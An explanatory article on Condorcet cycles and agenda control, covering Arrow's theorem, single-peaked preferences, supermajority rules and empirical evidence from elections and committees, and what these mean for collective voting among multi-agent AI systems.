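# Cycling and agenda control when AI agents decide collectively

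## What is a majority cycle, and what does it mean to control an agenda?

A majority cycle occurs when one majority of a group prefers option A to option B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. This can happen even when every member ranks the options consistently, because each majority is a different set of members. The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described the pattern in a 1785 essay, and writers also call it a Condorcet cycle or Condorcet's paradox. It is a topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into one decision.

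A group caught in a cycle usually still has to choose something. Its choice then depends on which options come to a vote, in what order, when the voting stops and what happens in a tie, all of which look like routine procedure. Whoever sets the options and their order controls the agenda, and can sometimes determine the result without casting a vote.

The same problem can arise when several AI agents, usually language models with separate roles and instructions, work on one task and have to settle on one answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of systems whose agents argue over several rounds. They found that voting had become a usual way to end the argument, more by convention than because anyone had systematically compared the alternatives.

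### Three reviewers, three releases

In an invented example, a company has three candidate releases of a program, A, B and C, and can ship only one. Three AI agents review them, one for cost, one for speed and one for safety, and rank them as follows.

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

Here, saying that an agent "prefers" A to B means only that it puts A above B when asked. Apart from the software setting, this is Condorcet's three-voter example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings.

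Each reviewer is consistent. The cost reviewer, for example, puts A above B and B above C, and so also puts A above C. In pairwise votes, the cost and safety reviewers choose A over B, the cost and speed reviewers choose B over C, and the speed and safety reviewers choose C over A. These two-to-one results form a cycle. Whichever release the company ships, two of its three reviewers would have preferred the same alternative.

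Suppose the company votes on two of the releases and then puts the winner against the third. There are three ways to do this.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | C loses, B goes on | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The release that enters last always wins, because each release loses to exactly one rival and the first vote eliminates the rival that would have beaten the last entrant. This happens even though no reviewer changes its ranking and the votes are counted correctly. A manager who wants C to win only has to hold the vote between A and B first.

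Splitting the options into batches has a similar effect. The economist Charles Plott called a choice procedure path independent if its result does not depend on how one first divides the options. Majority voting fails this test on the three rankings above. If the voters first compare A with B and B with C, then compare the two winners, A wins. If they start with A against C and B against C instead, B wins.

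### The parts of a procedure

An option is anything the group can choose, such as a release, a plan, an answer, a policy or a piece of model output. An agent is a voting member of the group. If the company replaced its cost reviewer with a script that reads the hosting bills and sorts the releases by price, the vote count would be the same. The broader term "evaluator" covers any model, metric or person that compares options in this way and whose comparisons the system combines with those of others.

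A single evaluator can also have cyclic preferences. Experiments had found that people's choices between pairs of options often form a cycle, and in 1954 Kenneth May suggested that this happens because a person may prefer one option to another when it is better on most criteria. Each criterion then works like a vote, so someone who weighed cost, speed and safety in this way would have cyclic preferences over A, B and C.

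The orchestrator is the program or model that assigns work to the agents, passes messages between them and collects their votes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an imagined code-review system, similar to the example here, in which an orchestrator sends a proposed code change to separate agents that check security, test coverage, style and architecture, then combines their findings into one review. This orchestrator doesn't count votes, but it decides what each agent examines and who receives each agent's findings. A developer who adds a vote to such a system could therefore naturally have the orchestrator set the agenda too.

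The agenda consists of the options put to the vote and the order or grouping in which the group votes on them. The agenda setter is whoever chooses the agenda, whether a human chair, an agent with the right to make proposals, or the orchestrator. Leaving an option out can affect the outcome, just as ordering the votes can. For example, if the reviewers never see B, C beats A and ships.

Some of the remaining rules matter only when voting doesn't produce a decision. A default is the option that stands if no proposal passes. If a new release needed the first-choice vote of all three reviewers, none would qualify and the version already in use would stay. A tie-breaking rule picks an outcome when the votes do not single one out. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, built a framework that contains both. Its agents discuss a problem for three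 rounds, unless set otherwise, and then vote. If they tie, they discuss for another round and vote again. If they reach the maximum number of rounds without a decision, the framework takes the first agent's solution. If our three reviewers used this framework and each voted for its favourite, each option would get one vote. If discussion changed no votes before the rounds ran out, and the cost reviewer was first on the list of agents, A would ship.

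A commit rule says when a provisional choice becomes final. Suppose the company drops its two-vote schedule and lets any release challenge the current choice, starting with A. C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, which returns the reviewers to where they began, so they need a rule for when to stop. C ships if the rule allows four challenges, B if it allows five, and A if it allows six. For agents that share a common store of findings, Anthropic recommends explicit stopping conditions: a time budget, a set number of cycles without new findings, or an agent whose job is to decide when the answer is sufficient. These conditions are meant for loops in which agents react to each other's messages, with no majorities involved, but each would also serve as a commit rule for a vote.

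So far the reviewers have voted sincerely, each choosing the release it prefers in the current ballot and ignoring later ones. Sophisticated voters consider the final outcome that each ballot leads to. Suppose A meets B and the winner meets C. The reviewers can work out that A would lose the second vote and B would win it, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B as the final outcome. The cost reviewer likes C least, so it votes for B even though it prefers A to B. The speed reviewer also votes for B. The safety reviewer votes for A because it wants C to win, but it is outvoted, and B goes on to beat C. The release that enters last no longer wins, but each of the three schedules still produces a different release, so the setter can still choose the outcome.

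### When one option beats all the others

A small change to the rankings removes the cycle. Suppose the speed reviewer still ranks B first but swaps the other two releases, so that its ranking becomes BAC. A still beats B by two votes to one, and now beats C by the same margin. This makes A a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Under sincere voting, A wins in all three schedules, so a setter who controls only the order can no longer choose the release. A setter who can remove A from the list can still get B chosen, because B beats C.

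Theorists use the term "core" for the set of options that no majority would vote to replace. If the voting rule lets a group other than a simple majority decide, the core is the set of options that no such group would vote to replace. The core was empty before the swap and contains only A after it.

The reviewers' first choices are the same before and after the swap, one each for A, B and C. A group with a cycle and a group with a clear Condorcet winner can therefore look identical when ballots record only first choices. The voting prompt in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), an experimental study of debating agents, collects ballots of this kind. It shows each agent a numbered list of solutions and asks it to reply only with the number of the one it votes for. To tell the two groups apart, anyone looking for cycles in the records of AI systems needs full rankings or the results of every pairwise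 vote.

Single-choice ballots can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 34% of voters rank three options XYZ, 33% rank them YZX and 33% rank them ZYX. X wins with the most first choices, even though in pairwise votes Y would beat X by 66 to 34 and Z by 67 to 33.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

In the early 1950s, the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid this problem. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet five conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a consistent group ranking, never a cycle. If everyone puts A above B, so must the group. No member may be a dictator, whose every strict preference becomes the group's. And the group's order of any two options may depend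 only on how the members rank those two. Majority voting by pairs fails only the second condition. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, always returns a consistent ranking but fails the last condition. When three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD, B leads A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A leads by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their order of A and B. Arrow's theorem does not imply that cycles are common, because a rule fails his test if it breaks a condition for even one possible combination of rankings. Of the 216 ways in which three voters can strictly rank three options, only 12 produce a majority cycle.

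The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. If the reviewers graded each release on a common scale, the company could order the releases by their median grade. With an odd number of reviewers, this method satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the grades must mean the same thing to every reviewer. If one reviewer's "good" may be another's "acceptable", a closely related impossibility result applies.

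There is a different reason to doubt that the theorem applies to evaluators that stand for fixed criteria. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options only one way, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that copes with every ranking it might have given. The same seems true of a script that sorts releases by price. Hurley's argument may well exempt such evaluators from the theorem, but their rankings can still produce a majority cycle, because a single combination of rankings is enough to create one.

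### Goals and facts

Condorcet's 1785 essay also contained a famous result in favour of majority voting, known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right. Then a majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

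It fails if the voters do worse than chance, and it loses its force if they all make the same mistakes. Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents. In each of Kaesberg's discussions, for instance, the agents were copies of one language model with different personas, and such copies may well make the same mistakes.

The jury theorem and the cycle belong to different kinds of disagreement. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes a long debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. A question of fact has a right answer. A yes-or-no question cannot produce a cycle, since a cycle needs at least three options, but a factual question with more possible answers can. For example, three agents could rank three murder suspects in the same cyclic pattern as the three releases. But one of the suspects committed the murder, and more evidence may break the cycle.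 If an agenda setter steered the group to the wrong suspect, someone could in principle discover the error.

When the three reviewers disagree about goals, no further test can show that C was the correct release. They may agree on every measurement of price, response time and failure rate and still rank the releases differently, because each puts a different quality first. Cycles matter most in this case because the setter picks among outcomes that each have a majority against them, and nothing outside the vote reveals a mistake.

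Writers on AI agents sometimes confuse combining preferences with finding a correct answer. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats each agent's solution as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of deciding exists. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion for problems with a correct answer, where the obvious standard is how often the group gets the answer right. By that standard, a best rule can exist. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, and with both answers equally likely at the start, majority voting is the most reliable rule. Questions of fact have their own difficulties, including paradoxes closely related to Condorcet's that arise when groups judge several connected propositions, but these don't make all methods of finding the answer equally bad.

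Most of the evidence on voting among AI agents comes from questions with factual answers. Motger and colleagues found that general knowledge and reasoning was the most common application, usually tested with question-answering benchmarks, and all seven of Kaesberg's datasets have answer keys. Such experiments can show whether voting makes a group of agents more accurate, but they provide little evidence about three reviewers who have all the facts right and want different releases.

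## Which kinds of disagreement produce cycles?

Three agents with three different first choices can still have a Condorcet winner, depending on how their full rankings combine. Some patterns of disagreement rule out cycles, while others make them almost unavoidable.

### Disagreement along one line

Suppose the three reviewers have settled on a release and must decide whether to test it for 4, 12 or 48 hours before it ships. The speed reviewer ranks the options 4, 12, 48. The cost reviewer ranks them 12, 48, 4, because testing is expensive but failures after launch cost even more. The safety reviewer ranks them 48, 12, 4. Each has a different favourite, but a majority prefers 12 hours to either alternative. The cost and safety reviewers prefer it to 4 hours, and the cost and speed reviewers prefer it to 48.

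The economist Duncan Black explained this in 1948. He considered options that lie along a line, such as durations or tax rates, and voters who each have one favourite and like options less the further they lie from it on either side. He called such preferences single-peaked because a graph of them has one peak. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the equivalent condition that, of any three options on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last.

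When an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle, is a Condorcet winner. If a rival lies to its left, the median voter and everyone further right form a majority against the rival. The same reasoning applies to a rival on the right. If the winner is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those options beats all the others. Repeating this gives a complete majority ranking with no cycle. With an even number of voters, options between the two middle favourites can tie, but strict majorities still don't cycle.

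One ranking with the wrong shape is enough to remove the guarantee against cycles. Suppose the safety reviewer decides that 12 hours of testing is worse than 4 because it gives false confidence, and so now ranks the options 48, 4, 12. Then 4 hours beats 12, 12 beats 48, and 48 beats 4. The rankings now have the same pattern as those of releases A, B and C.

Incomplete ballots can have the same effect. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) describes a cycle among voters who rank only their top options, even though every ballot could be completed in a single-peaked way. Suppose four of nine agents rank 4 hours first and leave the other two options tied, three rank 48 first, then 12, then 4, and two rank 12 hours first and leave the others tied. Then 4 hours beats 48 by four votes to three, 48 beats 12 by three to two, and 12 beats 4 by five to four. If the first four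 had completed their ballots as 4, 12, 48, then 12 hours would have beaten both rivals. An orchestrator that asks agents only for their top choices may therefore find a cycle that full rankings would not contain.

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that still rules out cycles when the number of voters is odd. Preferences over three options are value-restricted if there is one option that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The condition has to hold for every set of three, but it can hold in a different way each time. Single-peaked preferences always satisfy it, because in any set of three, nobody ranks the middle option last.

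Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Two majorities of the same group always share at least one member, so somebody ranks the options ABC. If C also beats A, then by the same reasoning somebody ranks them BCA and somebody else ranks them CAB. Between them, these three voters put every option in every position, which violates value restriction.

With the agents' full rankings, anyone can check for this by going through the options three at a time. A failed check doesn't prove there is a cycle, since other voters may outweigh the three who could cause one. If two more reviewers joined the original three and both ranked the releases CAB, C would beat A four votes to one and B three to two.

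Value restriction also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of options grows. Members of a value-restricted group can hold at most four of the six possible rankings of three options, and at most 45 of the 720 possible rankings of six options.

### Several issues at once

Many decisions involve more than one dimension. Suppose the reviewers must also choose what share of users receives the release on the first day. Each reviewer now has a favourite combination of testing time and user share, which is a point on a plane. In the simplest model, a reviewer prefers whichever of two combinations is nearer to its favourite.

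If the current proposal lies off the straight line through the cost and speed reviewers' favourite points, moving it straight towards that line brings it nearer to both points, so both reviewers vote for the move. The same is true of the other two pairs of reviewers and their lines. Unless all three favourites lie on one line, no proposal can lie on all three pairs' lines, so at least one pair of reviewers will always agree on a change.

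In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a proposal can survive a majority vote against any alternative. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) states the condition for an odd number of voters with different favourites. One voter's favourite must lie exactly at the proposal. The other voters must pair off so that each pair's two favourites lie on opposite sides of the proposal, on a straight line through it. If one member of a pair supports a move away from the proposal, the other opposes it, so their votes cancel.

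This almost never happens, because a slight shift in one voter's favourite breaks its pair. In *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, Tovey (2010) treats the favourites as random draws from a spread-out distribution. The probability that an unbeaten point exists is then zero in two dimensions if the number of voters is odd, and zero in three or more dimensions for any number of voters. In two dimensions, small groups with an even number of voters are an exception. With four voters an unbeaten point always exists, because a change needs three votes, but with 12 voters the probability is at most about 3%.

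The result also holds for preferences that aren't measured by distance. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, studied a much wider class of smooth preferences over several dimensions. He found that the known conditions for a stable majority choice fail with even modest differences in taste and are, for most purposes, about as strict as complete unanimity. The symmetry requirement also remains in very large populations. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, proved that at a stable point, the number of voters who want to move in any range of directions must equal the number who want to move in the opposite range.

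Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that once the symmetry fails, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. How much this matters depends on how badly the symmetry fails, which Miller measures with a circle called the yolk. A median line is a line with no more than half of the favourites on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Under perfect symmetry, all median lines cross at one point and the yolk has no width. Otherwise, each vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter.

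In simulations with randomly scattered voters, the yolk's radius was about a quarter as large with several hundred voters as with most small groups. Miller concludes that talk of chaos under majority rule may be exaggerated, but he also shows that the yolk can be much larger when voters form two opposed clusters. A team of three or five AI agents resembles the small groups in these simulations, so it would probably have little of the stability that large groups have.

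Plott's condition applies when the group may choose any point on the plane. A short list of options is less likely to produce a cycle, because the combination that would defeat the current choice may not be on it. But single-peaked preferences guarantee that there is no cycle only in one dimension. Elkind and colleagues prove that any rankings of up to four options fit a two-dimensional version of single-peaked preferences, and that any rankings of up to 16 fit a three-dimensional version. So knowing that agents care about two or three issues, and have a favourite point on each, doesn't rule out a cycle.

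### Dividing a fixed resource

Cycles are especially hard to avoid when agents divide a resource they all want. Suppose three agents share 100 units of compute, each cares only about its own share, and two votes are enough to change the split. They start with 34, 33 and 33 units.

| Proposed split (agents 1, 2, 3) | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|
| 40, 60, 0 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| 60, 0, 40 | Agents 1 and 3 |
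| 0, 40, 60 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| 40, 60, 0 | Agents 1 and 2 |

The last proposal is the same as the first, so the agents have completed a cycle. Starting from a different split would not help. In any split of 100 units, at least one agent has 34 or more, and the other two can vote to take those units and share them, so the core is empty.

The cycle depends on the assumption that every agent always wants more. If none of them could use more than 30 units, the starting split would satisfy all three and none would vote to change it. Agents that cared only about finishing the joint task might also agree on the split that finished it soonest. The cycle occurs only if the agents' instructions make each one put its own part of the work first and the resource is too small for all of them.

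Similar trouble arises when a group divides whole items, such as machines or tasks. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups with as many items as agents, in which each agent gets one item and cares only about its own. Five agents and five items allow 120 assignments. The group may move to a new assignment if at least as many agents prefer it as prefer the current one, so a tie is enough.

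They proved that, with five or more agents, such steps usually lead from any assignment to almost any other. At most two assignments cannot be reached, and in those, all the agents or all but one get their last choice. In an example with seven agents, a series of steps leads from a sensible assignment to one in which many agents hold the item they like least. Each step makes some agents slightly worse off and others much better off, or the reverse, and the vote does not account for the size of these gains and losses.

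There are two exceptions. If all the agents have different favourites, giving each its favourite beats every alternative. If exactly two agents share a favourite, both have the same second choice, and no other agent ranks that second choice first, the group stays within a pair of tied assignments, though it may move between them. If five agents ranked five items at random, these exceptions would cover only about 6% of cases. Brandt and colleagues note that majority cycles are more frequent in assignment than in voting generally.

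### How many votes a change needs

Requiring more votes for a change makes cycles harder to form. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published the general result in 1979. Every voting rule has a Nakamura number, and some combination of consistent rankings can produce a cycle if and only if there are at least that many options.

For a rule that needs q of n votes, with q less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

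| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Most options that can never cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 3 |

The formula comes from counting the agents left out of each winning group. In a cycle of four options, one winning group prefers A to B, another B to C, another C to D, and another D to A. If an option needs four of five votes to win, each group leaves out at most one agent, so the four groups together leave out at most four, and at least one agent belongs to all of them. That agent would have to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which no consistent ranking allows.

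A fifth option removes this protection. If five agents rank the options ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, four of them prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and so on until four prefer E to A. A four-of-five rule also doesn't stabilise the division of 100 units of compute among five agents, because there are far more than five possible splits. The agent with the largest share always has at least 20 units, and the other four can vote to take them.

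When the options form a continuous space, the majority needed to guarantee an unbeaten option depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of options. Miller reports a 1979 theorem by Joseph Greenberg for voters with a generalised form of single-peaked preferences. In two dimensions, a rule that requires more than two-thirds of the votes always leaves at least one point unbeaten. In three dimensions the rule must require more than three-quarters, and in m dimensions more than m/(m + 1). A four-of-five rule therefore guarantees an unbeaten point in up to three dimensions. But a high threshold can leave many points unbeaten, including a poor one that the group happens to start from.

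### Cycles by chance

These theorems show when a cycle is possible, but not how likely one is. To estimate that probability, theorists usually start by assuming that each member of the group picks a ranking independently and at random, with all possible rankings equally likely. They call this assumption impartial culture.

For three agents and three options, this makes the probability of a cycle 5.6%, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. In six of these, the three agents hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each. In the other six, they hold the reversed rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. As the number of agents increases, the probability rises towards about 8.8%.

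The probability depends much more on the number of options. In simulations with 25 voters who ranked the options at random, about 8% of groups had no Condorcet winner among three options, 24% had none among five, and 48% had none among ten.

Impartial culture is close to a worst case for cycles, because the options have no differences in quality that would make the rankings more alike. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) went beyond this assumption in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which studies how developers train language models on human judgments. A common method fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to human raters' choices. They proved that, without ties, such scores can match the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle, and then examined how likely a cycle is.

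They used a model named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which every response has a positive weight. A rater draws the first-place response at random, with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second from those that remain, and so on. A response with twice the weight of another has a two-thirds chance of ranking above it. All raters use the same weights but draw independently. If the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely.

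Liu and colleagues proved that, for three or more raters and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and on the limits within which the weights lie. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added. A cycle can still be unlikely on a short list. If three options have weights 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, less than half the rate for equal weights.

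A cycle somewhere on a long list may also be harmless. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. A group voting sincerely on one pair at a time would still choose the fourth. An agenda setter can change the result of such votes only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no response that beats every other. As the list grows, this becomes likely more slowly than a cycle does. With three raters, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses would cut it to about a tenth.

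The result depends on four assumptions: complete rankings without ties, independent draws, one set of weights for everyone, and weights that stay within fixed limits as the list grows. These assumptions give every possible ranking some chance of appearing, which excludes single-peaked preferences. Agents with single-peaked preferences would not produce a cycle even if they were choosing among a thousand testing times.

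Liu and colleagues slightly relax the requirement of common weights. A Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely if a minority of raters have arbitrary rankings, provided the others follow the Luce model. But their theorem allows no raters with arbitrary rankings in a group of three, one in a group of five and two in a group of seven.

### Copies, roles and criteria

All of these results concern rankings, regardless of who or what produces them. Applying them to AI agents is an inference, and only measurement can show how often real agents cycle.

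Copies of one model with the same prompt come closest to the assumptions of Liu and colleagues. If the copies always return the same ranking, no cycle can occur. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so separate runs can return different rankings. These rankings are independent draws from a common source unless the copies read each other's answers, as they do in a discussion. Personas like those in Kaesberg's experiments may also mean that the agents no longer share one source.

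The limits on the weights are more doubtful. If the options are twenty patches for a bug and ten of them don't compile, every copy may rank those ten below the rest, which any fixed limit on the weights would rule out. The other ten could still be close enough in quality for chance to produce a cycle.

A cycle of this kind would mostly be noise, and more copies should remove it. Under the Luce model, the option with the larger weight is more likely than not to win any pairwise comparison. So for a fixed list of options with unequal weights, the majority ranking of a large enough group will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which cannot contain a cycle. For a given number of copies, adding options makes a cycle more likely.

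Agents with different roles don't share one set of weights, and adding more agents with the same roles would not prevent a cycle. Three cost reviewers, three speed reviewers and three safety reviewers with the original rankings of A, B and C would produce the same cycle by six votes to three. The subject of their disagreement matters more here. Agents with different tolerances for risk may differ only on how long to test, and if each agent's preferences have a single peak, majority voting cannot cycle. Agents responsible for separate goals disagree along several dimensions, and if they can combine settings freely, a stable choice is the exception. If each agent also needs a share of the same compute budget, then for nearly any division of it, a majority could do better under another.

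Evaluators with fixed criteria, such as scripts that sort releases by price or response time, may involve no chance. The same releases always produce the same rankings, so a cycle that appears once will appear every time. Whether it appears depends on how the criteria are related across the releases. Suppose every faster release is also more expensive. The price and speed evaluators then rank the releases in opposite orders, so their votes cancel out in every pairwise comparison. If the group has one other evaluator, such as one for safety, that evaluator decides every comparison, so the majority follows its ranking and cannot cycle. With three others, the group cycles whenever those three would cycle on their own.

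## How often have cycles been found in human elections and committees?

Large electorates hardly ever produce majority cycles, although cycles would occur often if voters ranked the options at random. There is less evidence from parliaments and committees, but it includes several clear cases.

### National elections

*On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, because ordinary ballots record only first choices. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted each respondent's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last. They then worked out which party in each pair had a majority over the other.

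None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did. If voters had ranked just three options at random, about 22 of the 253 elections would have had a cycle. The surveys covered between five and six parties or candidates on average, so the expected number would be higher. Cycles further down the order were also rare. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

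A survey can miss a cycle or show a false one because of who happens to be sampled. To allow for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. Each was as large as the original, with some people included more than once and others left out. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. Cycles were most common in the samples for Peru's 2011 parliamentary election, at about 18%, and Iceland's 2003 election, at about 11%.

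In Peru's presidential election, about a quarter of the new samples had a cycle. But the survey probably underrepresented some groups of voters, and the cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella applied weights to correct for this. None of the 10,000 weighted samples had a cycle, and in 97% of them the former president Alejandro Toledo beat every rival. Weights exist for only some of the elections. In Croatia's 2007 election they made cycles more common, and 11% of the weighted samples had one.

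Close results do not make a cycle likely. The closest three-way contest in the data was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results were reversed and D66 still beat GroenLinks, the three parties would form a cycle. But only the 50 respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last favored both reversals.

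Ratings of individual politicians give similar results. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) used 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019, with an average of 930 respondents and about 11 politicians each. Of 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 formed a cycle, or about one in 881. Song also describes an analysis of Netflix customers' film ratings, which treated each set of three films as an election if more than 350 people had rated them. About one set in 2,000 had a cycle.

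### An earlier and less settled count

In 2014 the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen reviewed published studies of 265 elections, large and small. Cycles occurred in 25 of the elections, or 9.4%. That is close to the rate random rankings of three options would produce, and far above the rate Barbaro and Kurella found.

The 9.4% is hard to interpret as a frequency. As Song notes, almost all the studies in the review covered only a few elections. Researchers may be more likely to publish when they find a cycle, so the published cases probably overstate the true rate. The review also combines groups of very different sizes, and known cycles seem to be more common in small settings such as parliaments than in large electorates.

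Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of cycles remained unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data. Their surveys supply much of the missing data for national elections, but no comparable collection exists for committees or legislatures.

### Cycles in recorded votes

Some voting procedures collect enough information to show a cycle directly. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2009) describes a cycle in a Swiss referendum of November 2004. Voters in the canton of Bern chose between two reforms to the pay of state employees and the existing system, under which everyone received an automatic yearly rise. The cantonal parliament wanted rises to depend on performance. Opponents of that plan put forward a "people's amendment", which would have split the money for rises equally between automatic and performance-based ones. On the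 ballot, voters could state their preference between each pair of the three options.

| Comparison | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's plan against existing system | Parliament's plan | 109,812 to 102,796 |
| Existing system against people's amendment | Existing system | 106,832 to 104,144 |
| People's amendment against parliament's plan | People's amendment | 106,863 to 101,586 |

Parliament's plan became law because it was the only reform to beat the existing system, even though a majority preferred the people's amendment to Parliament's plan. Newspapers blamed confused voters. The canton did not publish individual ballots, so inconsistent answers from some voters can't be ruled out. But Bochsler found consistent results in most of the 389 municipalities, and argues that the cycle came from adding those results together.

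This cycle is surprising because the three options lie on a line, with the people's amendment in the middle. If voters' preferences had been single-peaked, nobody would have ranked the amendment last. Yet the right-wing parties and employers' associations recommended ranking parliament's plan first, the existing system second and the amendment last. Bochsler thinks strategic voting probably caused the cycle. Supporters of parliament's plan had a reason to vote against the amendment even if they preferred it to the existing system, because it was the stronger rival to their plan. A group can therefore produce a cycle in its votes even when its real preferences contain none.

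Cycles also occur in elections where voters rank the candidates. Electowiki's *Condorcet paradox* lists two American examples, a Minneapolis city council election in 2021 and an Oakland school board election in 2022. Both were very close, and one of the three majorities in the Oakland cycle was 11,370 to 11,322. The Minneapolis cycle was the only one in a database of 189 ranked American elections held between 2004 and 2022.

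Legislatures usually hold too few votes to expose a cycle. In the common procedure that Bochsler describes, members vote on rival amendments in pairs and then put the survivor against the status quo. With three options, this produces only two of the three pairwise results. Suppose a legislature votes on the three releases from the first example, and A beats B, then C beats A. The official record doesn't show whether C would also beat B, which would make C the Condorcet winner, or would lose to B, which would complete a cycle.

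The United States Senate left a fuller record in January 1925, when it was deciding what to do with the works at Muscle Shoals, a federal project in Alabama dating from the First World War. *A Paradox of Voting* (Neufeld, Hausman and Rapoport, 1994) reports a cycle in a series of Senate votes within one week and calls it a definitive example. The cycle appears in the votes themselves, so identifying it does not require guessing how the Senate would have voted on comparisons it never made. But the votes do not prove that each senator voted sincerely.

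Other parliamentary cases require more reconstruction. The political scientist William Riker estimated House members' preferences from their 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico, and concluded that those preferences formed a cycle. This method is open to challenge because a member's votes on two pairs of options often fit more than one ranking. Someone who votes for A over B and then for A over C may rank either B or C last, so the historian has to choose between the rankings using other evidence, such as party or speeches. Gerry Mackie argues that many of the assumptions behind such reconstructions do not hold.

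Electowiki also lists a cycle in a Norwegian parliamentary vote on where to put Oslo's main airport. In two Swedish cases from the 1920s and 1930s, some members created the cycle by voting strategically, much as Bochsler suspects happened in Bern. These cases establish that real legislatures can cycle, but they can't show how often, because historians looked for cycles in disputes that already seemed suspicious.

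### Committees with known preferences

In a laboratory, experimenters can set what each member wants, so they know in advance whether the group has a cycle. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had five-member committees choose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote, and rewarded each member according to the point chosen. Depending on the members' favourite points, some committees had a core, a point that no majority would replace with another, while others had an empty core, so that for every point a majority preferred some alternative.

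When a core existed, committees chose points at or near it. Fiorina and Plott compared several theories from economics, sociology, political science and game theory, and the core predicted the committees' choices best. When there was no core, the decisions were still less scattered than some theories of majority rule implied. Committees offered small rewards behaved quite differently from those offered large ones, which led Fiorina and Plott to question what unrewarded experiments can reveal about politics.

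More than a dozen similar experiments followed, most within two decades, and not all supported the core. In *Experiments on the Core* (1981), Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook reported contrary results from committees that could discuss the options freely. How well the core predicted the outcome seemed to depend on which options were available and on which of the options outside the core would beat each other. In theory, the second factor should not matter, because none of those options can beat the core. Free discussion may let a committee reach agreement in ways that a theory based on pairwise votes leaves out.

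Most committees meet more than once. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann took two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences and had each committee make a series of decisions with the same preferences. The results moved away from the core as the experiment went on, possibly because members who expect to meet again can take turns or return favours. Whether the core was empty had no noticeable effect on the committees' behaviour.

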